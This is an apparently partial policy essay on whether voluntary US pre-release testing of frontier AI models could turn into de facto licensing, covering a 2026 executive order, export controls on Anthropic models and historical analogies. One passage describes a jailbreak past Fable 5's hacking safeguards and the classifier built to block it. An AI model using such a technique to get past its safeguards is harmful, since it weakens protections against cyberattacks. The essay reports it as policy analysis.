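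The same worry arose about genetically engineered crops. In 2007 the US Department of Agriculture announced a voluntary scheme to help developers of genetically engineered plants comply with the rules on field trials. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2008 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records that members of the department's advisory panel feared the scheme would become an expensive "de facto mandatory program" for universities and other developers with little money if agencies considered participation when awarding research grants. This could have happened without any change to the scheme's text.

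A contract that required the test would be evidence for this route. So would an official citing a developer's refusal to take the test when denying it something unrelated. A private threat might leave no public evidence, so the lack of such evidence doesn't prove much.

One can object that the government had these powers before it tested any models and could use them without a testing programme. By Volokh's definition, voluntary testing creates a slippery slope only if it makes officials more likely to use those powers. It could, because a standing programme gives officials a specific request to make and lets them see at once who has refused. But a programme could also restrain officials by replacing the private, case-by-case demands that Frazier and Rozenshtein expected without one. Courts may also limit how much informal pressure officials can apply.

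### An invented example of the developer's choice

How much pressure would it take to make a developer comply? In a hypothetical example, a company has a new model ready, and officials ask for a 30-day review. Waiting would delay $300 million in sales, counted here as lost for simplicity. If the company refuses, officials may impose a sanction that would cost it $1 billion.

If the company cares only about its expected costs, it compares a certain loss of $300 million from waiting with the chance of a $1 billion sanction. At a 20% chance of the sanction, refusing has an expected cost of $200 million, so the company refuses. At 40%, the expected cost is $400 million, so it complies. The two costs are equal at 30%, which is the cost of waiting divided by the cost of the sanction. Officials can therefore get the company to comply without making punishment certain, or even likely.

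If the losses grow in proportion to time, a 90-day review would cost $900 million and the threshold would rise to 90%. The table also includes a 14-day review, the length industry officials requested in May.

| Length of the review | Cost of waiting | Chance of a $1 billion sanction above which the company complies | Sanction that would put the threshold at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $140 million | 14% | About $467 million |
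| 30 days | $300 million | 30% | $1 billion |
| 90 days | $900 million | 90% | $3 billion |

The losses might grow faster than this, because rivals could release better models during a long review. If waiting 90 days cost more than $1 billion, the company would refuse even if it were certain to be sanctioned.

A shorter review therefore does less harm to a developer, but a smaller threat is also enough to make the developer accept it. The shorter window in the June order, which relieved Sacks, thus also makes companies easier to pressure. If they can take part without delaying their releases, as he said, taking part costs them close to nothing. Even at a cost of $10 million, a 1% chance of the sanction would make a company indifferent between taking part and refusing. Nearly every developer would then comply, and compliance would be little evidence of whether a developer had felt free to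 refuse.

The example leaves out any benefit from the test itself. If the testers found a flaw and fixing it early was worth $100 million to the company, the net cost of a 30-day review would fall to $200 million and the threshold to 20%. The example also leaves out the company's later models. If refusing the test made officials hostile to the next three releases, it could cost the company far more than a single sanction, which would lower the threshold further.

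### Every rival takes part

When only a few developers submit their models, outsiders can infer very little from a refusal, but the holdouts look worse as more developers join. The developers most confident in their safeguards have the least to fear and may volunteer first. Customers and reporters then become more suspicious of the others, which gives the next most confident developer a reason to join. In theory this can continue until only a developer with something to hide would refuse. Two developers had agreements with the US institute in August 2024, and five had them by May 2026, so a refusal would be more conspicuous now. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise expects companies that decline to face informal pressure and reputational risk, particularly once their peers take part.

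This reasoning holds only if outsiders see a refusal to be tested as a sign of danger. If they do, developers would probably join soon after their rivals, without any new law or threat, and would mention what customers or the press would think. A developer that refused would have to keep explaining why in public.

However, a company can have innocent reasons to refuse. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, helps decide which models count as dangerously good at hacking, and its criteria are classified. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models qualify, and that a foreign company could face trouble at home for handing its model to an American intelligence agency. Wide participation doesn't prove that companies are being pressured either, because developers get free expert testing, which can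 find flaws before attackers do. Bad publicity is also much weaker than a veto, because a developer willing to endure it can still release its model.

### Buyers, insurers and courts expect the test

A voluntary test could become a requirement in practice without the government mandating it. In American law, a company can be liable for harm if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, a level lawyers call the standard of care. The law firm Ropes & Gray predicts that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become such standards. A victim of an AI-enabled attack could sue the developer and ask why it skipped a test that its competitors took. An insurer might then charge more to cover an untested model, and a bank might refuse to buy one.

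As a comparison, Ropes & Gray cites California's certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state. The framework formally applies only to those companies, but the firm thinks standards written for one purpose can quickly shape what the wider market expects. This is a forecast. Stronger evidence would be a court ruling that treated a developer's refusal of a government test as careless, an insurance application with questions about CAISI, or a sales contract that required CAISI's review.

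This route is weak because the test certifies little. CAISI doesn't issue a pass mark, and buyers usually cannot read its findings. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the developer's own safeguards. Lawyers might also advise developers against taking part. Ropes & Gray warns that companies sharing information about software flaws through the order's new cybersecurity clearinghouse could later be subpoenaed for it. Test reports might create a similar risk if they record a danger the developer knew about and did not fix.

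Lyons and Sacks oppose licensing, but both wanted lawsuits to discipline developers, which would make this route more likely. Courts would need some measure of reasonable care, and a government test that most of the industry already takes is an obvious candidate. A developer could still release an untested model and accept the legal risk, which it could not do under an approval requirement.

### Officials choose who gets early access

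With early access to a powerful model, a bank can find weaknesses in its own software before criminals do, and a technology company can build products before its competitors can. If officials help choose who gets the model first, companies have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Under the June order, developers and the government are to select the trusted partners together. Ropes & Gray thinks this could create a tiered system in which some companies regularly get the most capable models before others.

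Voluntary testing could turn into de facto licensing if the first, limited release became the one that mattered commercially, or if officials kept postponing the general release. It could also change who supports the scheme, as in Volokh's gun example, where registration might gradually weaken the group most opposed to confiscation. Early access might strengthen companies that benefit from the arrangement and would defend it, or want it imposed on their rivals.

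Masnick (2026), in *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad They Won’t Show You What’s In*, a commentary on the site Techdirt, suspects that the administration let favoured companies write the rules. He quotes a Wired report that the White House briefed large AI companies on its framework in August but kept the testing criteria from everyone else, including smaller start-ups. He also quotes a New York Times report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would secure their lead by persuading the White House to adopt tighter restrictions. These reports establish that rivals feared Anthropic and OpenAI would influence the rules, but not that they did.

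It would be more worrying if a company lost its early access after a dispute with the administration, or if the gap between the limited release and the public one grew. But developers were already restricting early access before the order, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Somebody has to choose who first receives a model that is good at hacking, and officials may know better than a developer which hospitals or utilities are most exposed. Their involvement becomes control only if the developer cannot add other recipients or go ahead with the general release.

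### The commitments and reporting duties of 2023

The United States has already gone from voluntary commitments to a legal duty once. In July 2023, as Levi and colleagues recall, leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would check their models for safety and security problems before releasing them. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training plans, how they protected finished models from theft, and their safety test results.

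This seems to be weaker support for the first route than the three-month timeline suggests. Developers had to report, but they did not have to submit to a government test or wait for consent. It is also doubtful that the commitments caused the reporting duty. The same White House sought both, and it based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which it could have used without any commitments from the companies. The commitments may have been just the part of its policy it could announce first.

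The duty also ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about 15 months after Biden signed it. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived, and the new administration later expanded the programme. Levi and colleagues see the framework of June 2026 as a continuation of the 2023 commitments, now focused on cybersecurity and national security. Trump's framework invites companies to give access, whereas Biden's order compelled them to report. Masnick overlooks this important difference in calling the framework more or less the same plan as Biden's order.

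The compulsory part disappeared and the voluntary part remained, the reverse of what people who fear a slippery slope would expect. That was largely the result of an election, however, and another election could bring the duty back. The episode is good evidence that a president can turn a subject of voluntary promises into a legal duty within months, but it does little to show that the promises made this more likely or that nobody could undo it.

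### Genetically engineered crops

The FDA has a much longer record of voluntary consultation. In 1992 it decided that most foods from genetically engineered crops would not need its approval before sale, but it encouraged developers to consult it first. A developer sends the agency a summary of its own safety data. The agency looks for unresolved problems and, if it finds none, replies that it has no further questions. Jaffe (2016) argues for mandatory approval in *Genetically Engineered Foods and their Regulation* and stresses that this letter gives no opinion on whether the food is safe.

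In January 2001 the agency proposed to make part of this process compulsory. FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) would have required developers to submit their data and then wait at least 120 days before selling a new food. The agency proposed this even though it believed that every developer with such a food on the American market had already consulted it. It had held three public meetings and received more than 35,000 comments, and some people doubted that companies would keep consulting it voluntarily. The agency also expected later products to raise harder questions. It emphasised that it was not proposing mandatory approval, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001).

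The agency never finished the rule. FDA's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2003), its list of planned rules for that autumn, omitted the proposal. By July 2008 FDA had taken no action, and its officials told GAO that the rule might no longer be needed because the voluntary process was working well. A web page archived in 2012, FDA's *Plant Biotechnology for Food and Feed*, still described the rule as a proposal.

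Congress did not impose a requirement either. Jaffe describes a 2004 bill by Senator Richard Durbin that would have given the agency power to approve these crops, but Congress did not act on it. In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have made the consultation compulsory by blocking commercial planting until the developer had the agency's letter, but it did not become law. The consultation remains voluntary, according to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*. In 2024 the agency introduced a simpler option, a voluntary meeting, for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

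Participation stayed very high. The agency had completed more than 45 consultations by January 2001 and 72 by July 2008. The American Seed Trade Association's *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025) puts the total at about 200 and says that nearly every food crop sold with genes from other organisms had gone through the process. One company may have completed many of these consultations. But CSPI's *Rule on genetically engineered food stalled at FDA*, a 2002 statement by a consumer group that wanted mandatory approval, says that Monsanto may have inadvertently sold a type of engineered canola without consulting the agency.

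This record supports part of Sacks's warning and counts against the rest. GAO reports that, in the agency's experience, companies did not sell their crops until they had received its letter, which is close to de facto licensing. Yet the process did not become compulsory in more than 30 years, although the agency itself had proposed a mandate and parts of the food industry supported one. The officials' explanation in 2008 also fits Ball and Frazier's prediction that a working voluntary process reduces demand for a compulsory one.

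Even costly accidents did not lead to a mandate. In 2000, StarLink corn, which regulators had approved only for animal feed, was found in taco shells and other foods. Economists estimated that corn producers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue. In 2006, unapproved engineered rice entered the food supply, and several countries restricted imports of American rice. A rice industry representative told GAO that safety assessments should be mandatory. But neither accident is known to have harmed anyone's health, so they are weak evidence of how Congress would react to an AI-enabled attack that hurt people.

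Companies waited for the letter for both commercial and legal reasons, and the legal ones also limit the comparison with AI. The seed association says that consulting the agency builds confidence among buyers and gives products some credibility abroad, which resembles the route through market expectations. But the FDA can also seize unsafe food, ask a court to stop its sale and seek criminal prosecution, and it must approve any new substance that counts as a food additive. A company that ignored the agency's questions would risk enforcement action by the same officials after launch. CAISI has no such powers, so an AI developer would have a comparable legal reason to wait only if another part of the government could take action against it.

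## What did the US executive order of June 2026 set up, and what did it rule out?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their models with the strongest hacking abilities before releasing them to other organisations. It also stated that the section on this scheme did not authorise mandatory licensing. This provision only stops officials from using that section as their authority to require licences, though Sacks and others took it for a ban on licensing.

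### Mythos and the "FDA drug" remark

The order was a response to Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. On 7 April, the company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave the model to a group of partners that included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic has commercial reasons to call its own model powerful, but the British government's tests also suggested that it was, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber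 capabilities*.

On 4 May The New York Times reported that the administration was discussing an executive order to create a working group of technology executives and officials (Mickle, Barnes, Frenkel and colleagues, *White House Considers Vetting A.I. Models Before They Are Released*, 2026). The group would design an oversight process, and one option was a formal government review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) says the plan was modelled on Britain's approach. Britain's institute cannot stop a release, so a plan that copied it faithfully would not have been licensing.

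Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described something much stricter on Fox Business on 6 May. He said the administration was studying an order under which models that might create security problems would be released "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Taken literally, this would require developers to prove such models safe and get approval before releasing them. Hassett expected the process to apply first to Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*.

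The White House began to retreat the same evening, when its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). On 7 May a senior official told Politico that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted "partnership" with companies. By 8 May officials were preparing an order that would not require government approval, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported.

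Others in the administration probably shared Hassett's view. The day before his interview, Politico reported that the White House was considering a system that could require developers to go through the government before releasing a model. The official who played down his remarks also conceded that "one or two people" in the administration were very intent on regulation, according to Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026).

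### What Section 3 set up

Most of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer systems and prosecuting people who use AI to break into them. Only Section 3 deals with model releases. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

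Section 3(a) creates the test, which the order calls a "classified benchmarking process". Agencies use it to measure a model's hacking ability and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. Read strictly, the clause lets the director decide only where the threshold lies. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, takes it to mean that the NSA also has the final say on which models exceed it. The difference may matter little in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold largely controls which models are above it.

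The test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI also tests for biological dangers.

Because the test is secret, Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider whether their staff have the security clearances needed to take part in classified evaluations. Dean Ball pointed out that most laboratory employees have no clearance, so the people training a model may not know whether the scheme covers it. Secrecy does prevent developers from training a model to do well or badly on the questions. But Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher who welcomed the order, thought the NSA could keep its questions private and still let anyone submit a model for scoring.

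Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework as things developers "would be able to" do, so it places no duty on them. First, they can ask whether a model they are developing is covered. The order sets no deadline for the answer, which Neil Chilson criticised when Trump signed the order. A developer that wanted an answer before setting a release date could therefore have to wait a long time.

Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property. The order doesn't require officials to report what they find, and it doesn't specify what should happen if they think the model is too dangerous to release. A developer could therefore receive a very bad result and still release the model without violating the order. The day before the cancelled signing, Mitchell (2026) had reported in *Trump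 AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft would put off deciding what to do about models found too dangerous to release.

Officials may also want early access for reasons other than safety. One told Politico that any review before release was partly meant to let intelligence agencies study and exploit the models before Russia and China learned of their capabilities. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) considers this a basic difference from drug approval. The FDA is a civilian agency that publishes evaluations, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas the NSA normally works in secret. Görgen was writing about the May draft, but the signed order gives the NSA the same role.

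Finally, developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, which suggests whom the drafters wanted to help. The order has no rule for settling disagreements about partners and no deadline for officials to respond to a developer's list. Anthropic had picked its first Mythos partners itself. Under the framework, a developer that accepted the government's help would have to negotiate its partner list or risk a dispute with officials.

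### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Public release comes later, and the order sets no date or time limit for it. Many summaries get this end point wrong. An Associated Press report, which ran as Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), describes vetting "for up to a month before their public release". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) also counts the 30 days back from public release.

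Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September. The government could have access from 2 August. If the partners then spend six weeks finding and repairing weaknesses in their systems, the public gets the model on 13 October, 72 days after the government first saw it. If the partners need only a day, the whole process takes about a month.

This weakens Sacks's claim that the shorter period would let developers take part without delaying new models. The claim would be true if the government's 30 days overlapped with work the developer had to do anyway and the stage with trusted partners was short. But when Trump signed the order, Anthropic's partners had already had Mythos for eight weeks, and the public still could not use it. The delay suggests that the partner stage may take longer than the government's, but it is not evidence of government control, because Anthropic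 chose it.

The 30 days are also a maximum for one stage, and the order does not require a developer to use all of them. If a developer wanted to release a model straight to the public, without releasing it to partners first, the clause would not make clear which date to count the days from.

### What changed after the May draft

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May. The draft's third section is nearly identical to that of the signed order. The main change was the cut from 90 days to 30. The signed order also requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary "through" the director of NIST, whereas the draft had them consult the director directly.

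The second change gave Commerce a more senior voice but no power to decide. It may reflect a dispute over who should evaluate models, since Görgen, citing The Washington Post, describes the department and the spy agencies as rivals for that role. Neither version names CAISI.

Sacks won the shorter window, and a source told Axios that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had also pushed for the language on mandatory licensing. If so, they had succeeded before the May signing, since the draft already contained that language.

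Sacks is also said to have secured an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. On the day of the signing, he said it was meant for a major advance in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not for a routine update, such as Anthropic's from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, according to NewsBusters. The White House science office wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But the order has no exception for routine updates. Its threshold depends on what a model can do, so an update to a model already above the threshold would presumably be above it too. The NSA could define the threshold as Sacks described, but the public could not check whether it had, because the threshold is secret.

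Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay, but "he lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Cooksey seems right that the text barely changed, but he understates how much the shorter window matters to developers.

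### What the disclaimer covers

Under Section 3(c), nothing "in this section shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. Preclearance means getting official consent in advance, so the list covers both licensing a developer and approving a single model.

Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also describes the text as forbidding it. The wording is weaker than that. Officials cannot cite Section 3 as the source of a power to license models, but the section doesn't stop them from using any such power they may have from another source.

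Levi and colleagues paraphrase the sentence as if it covered the whole order, although it is limited to "this section". The mistake matters little in practice, because no other section deals with permission to release a model. More importantly, the sentence doesn't affect any law outside the order. Section 5 explicitly preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes the Commerce Department's power to require export licences. Presidents put nearly the same clause in most of their orders, so it isn't evidence of a plan to license models by another route, but it does mean that officials could do so without contradicting the order.

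| Possible step | Would Section 3(c) prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An agency cites Section 3 as its authority to block a release | Yes |
| An agency requires a licence under another law, such as export control law | No, because Section 5 preserves powers under other laws |
| A department buys only from developers that join the framework | Probably not, because the others could still release their models |
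| Officials ask a developer to wait, and it agrees | No, because a request is not a requirement |
| A later president signs a new order | No |
| Congress makes testing or approval compulsory | No |

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, already supported the last step. He responded to the order by calling on Congress to make "that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory".

Section 3(c) also doesn't mention mandatory testing, which by itself is not licensing, preclearance or permitting, so people misread the disclaimer when they quote it as a promise that testing will stay voluntary. Section 3 could not support a testing mandate anyway, because it describes the framework as voluntary.

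Developers could not enforce the disclaimer in court, because under Section 5, which is also standard wording, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials began to treat the framework as compulsory, a developer could not sue them simply for breaking the order, though it might have a case under the Constitution or whatever law the officials had used.

The president may have given up very little by including the sentence, since Ball and Frazier doubted that existing law let him order developers to submit to vetting. The sentence's main value is probably political. A developer that refused a test could quote it in public, and an administration that punished the refusal would have to explain why.

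### Whether a developer could refuse

Some people thought at the time that the disclaimer settled the matter. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wanted firmer rules, describes the arrangements for sharing models as "purely voluntary". It predicts that the order will change little, because the leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who also wanted more regulation, complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Sacks was a little more cautious than his phrase "expressly forbids" suggests. He wrote that officials might try to extend the scheme and that this needed watching, but he did not believe Trump would allow it, a reassurance that depends on who is president.

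Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the order with some reluctance, thought the right to refuse meant very little. He argued that developers could legally stay out but would face the consequences of refusing the president, so he expected every leading developer to join. He also worried that officials could take longer than 30 days or ask for concessions in return for cooperating. Adam Thierer similarly called the order a win for the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" in dealings between industry and the military. Ball, who had proposed a voluntary test a month earlier, thought the order was preparing the machinery for a licensing regime.

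The order's disclaimer is weak evidence that it created a licence, despite Mowshowitz's argument that there would otherwise be no need to deny it. Sacks and others had been warning about licensing for weeks, so a sincere drafter would have had good reason to answer them. Mowshowitz's argument about pressure is better, and the order's text does little to counter it. The order doesn't mention developers that stay out, which Arnold & Porter thinks could leave agencies room to create incentives for joining.

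The supporters of the first view were right that the order legally required nothing of developers and that no official could use Section 3 to stop a release. Mowshowitz was predicting how officials would behave, and his prediction could not be confirmed or refuted from the wording of the order.

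## Did the US government control releases anyway in June and July 2026?

The government in effect controlled releases for about four weeks. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that under export law it needed a licence before foreigners could use its two newest models, and the company took both offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to release its new model only to customers the government had cleared, and OpenAI did so. Officials took neither action under the order, whose voluntary framework was not ready until August.

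| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | The Wall Street Journal reports that the White House opposes wider access to Mythos |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires an export licence for both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to approved partners only |
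| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Mythos before the order

The White House was already trying to influence who could use Anthropic's models in April, when it objected to the company's plan to give the original Mythos to about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to concerns about security and computing power.

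Anthropic seems to have accepted a government role after that. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that they approved it. No law required Anthropic to submit the list, so officials were already approving customers informally. The company later told them it had added about 50 more names. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked, but the longer list had damaged trust. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5.

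### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald. If so, the government told Anthropic to suspend access three days after a release it had approved.

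Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). The privacy association IAPP quotes another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last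 resort after begging them for hours". But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Both sides agree that officials first asked Anthropic to act without a legal order, and that Lutnick sent the letter the same day. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government intended to cut off American users too, even though the letter restricted only foreigners.

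### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for a named item immediately, without the public notice and comments that a rule would involve, according to Lawfare. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

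The process has few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can require a licence without their formal agreement.

The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. On the department's reading, if a Canadian engineer at a bank in Chicago asked Fable 5 to check some code, Anthropic would be exporting technology to Canada and would need a licence. The same applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. A breach could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times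 (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Even a check at login would have missed many people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build models into their own software, which sends requests automatically for whoever is using it. With no time to build a filter, Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone, which it did by 10 that evening. Its older models stayed available.

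It is uncertain whether export law covers this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. BIS had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

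The government can reasonably answer that a model that could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities is the kind of thing export law exists to control. Export law has long covered software and intangible technology, as the export lawyer Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. This supports some control on such models better than it supports requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world, including citizens of close allies. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

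### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that he did not say which military uses he had in mind. A source told Albergotti that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. The public evidence doesn't establish how much weight officials gave each worry.

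Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial. As the company understood it, the technique consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests the company ran over the next two weeks, in which three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company warned that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, developers could release almost nothing new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

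Fox Business gives a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. It describes no evidence for this, whereas Anthropic named the models it tested and described what each could do. Anthropic's tests weaken the case for restricting its models alone, but they don't prove that officials had no reason to worry. A small flaw in Fable's safeguards could matter more than the same flaw in Haiku's, because anyone who managed to get further past them would have access to a model that is far better at hacking.

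### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, which then go to an older model.

CAISI helped decide whether this was enough. The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and that the company then made more. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported this correctly, the government's testers thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had led to the shutdown. Strong safeguards can still have one weakness, but the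 testers' praise makes the shutdown look harsher.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and for its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

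Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether. According to Spencer Fane's summary of his letter, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols and standards for current and future releases. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gives no criteria for this decision and no right of appeal.

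The promise about future models matters most for testing. Anthropic promised in its own announcement to give government partners expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It did not promise to wait for their consent. Testing remained legally voluntary, but if Anthropic now refused, Commerce could call that a broken commitment and reimpose the controls, which made refusing much riskier for this one developer.

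Lutnick himself described his department's role as including approval. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI received no such letter. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. On 24 June Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, and reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

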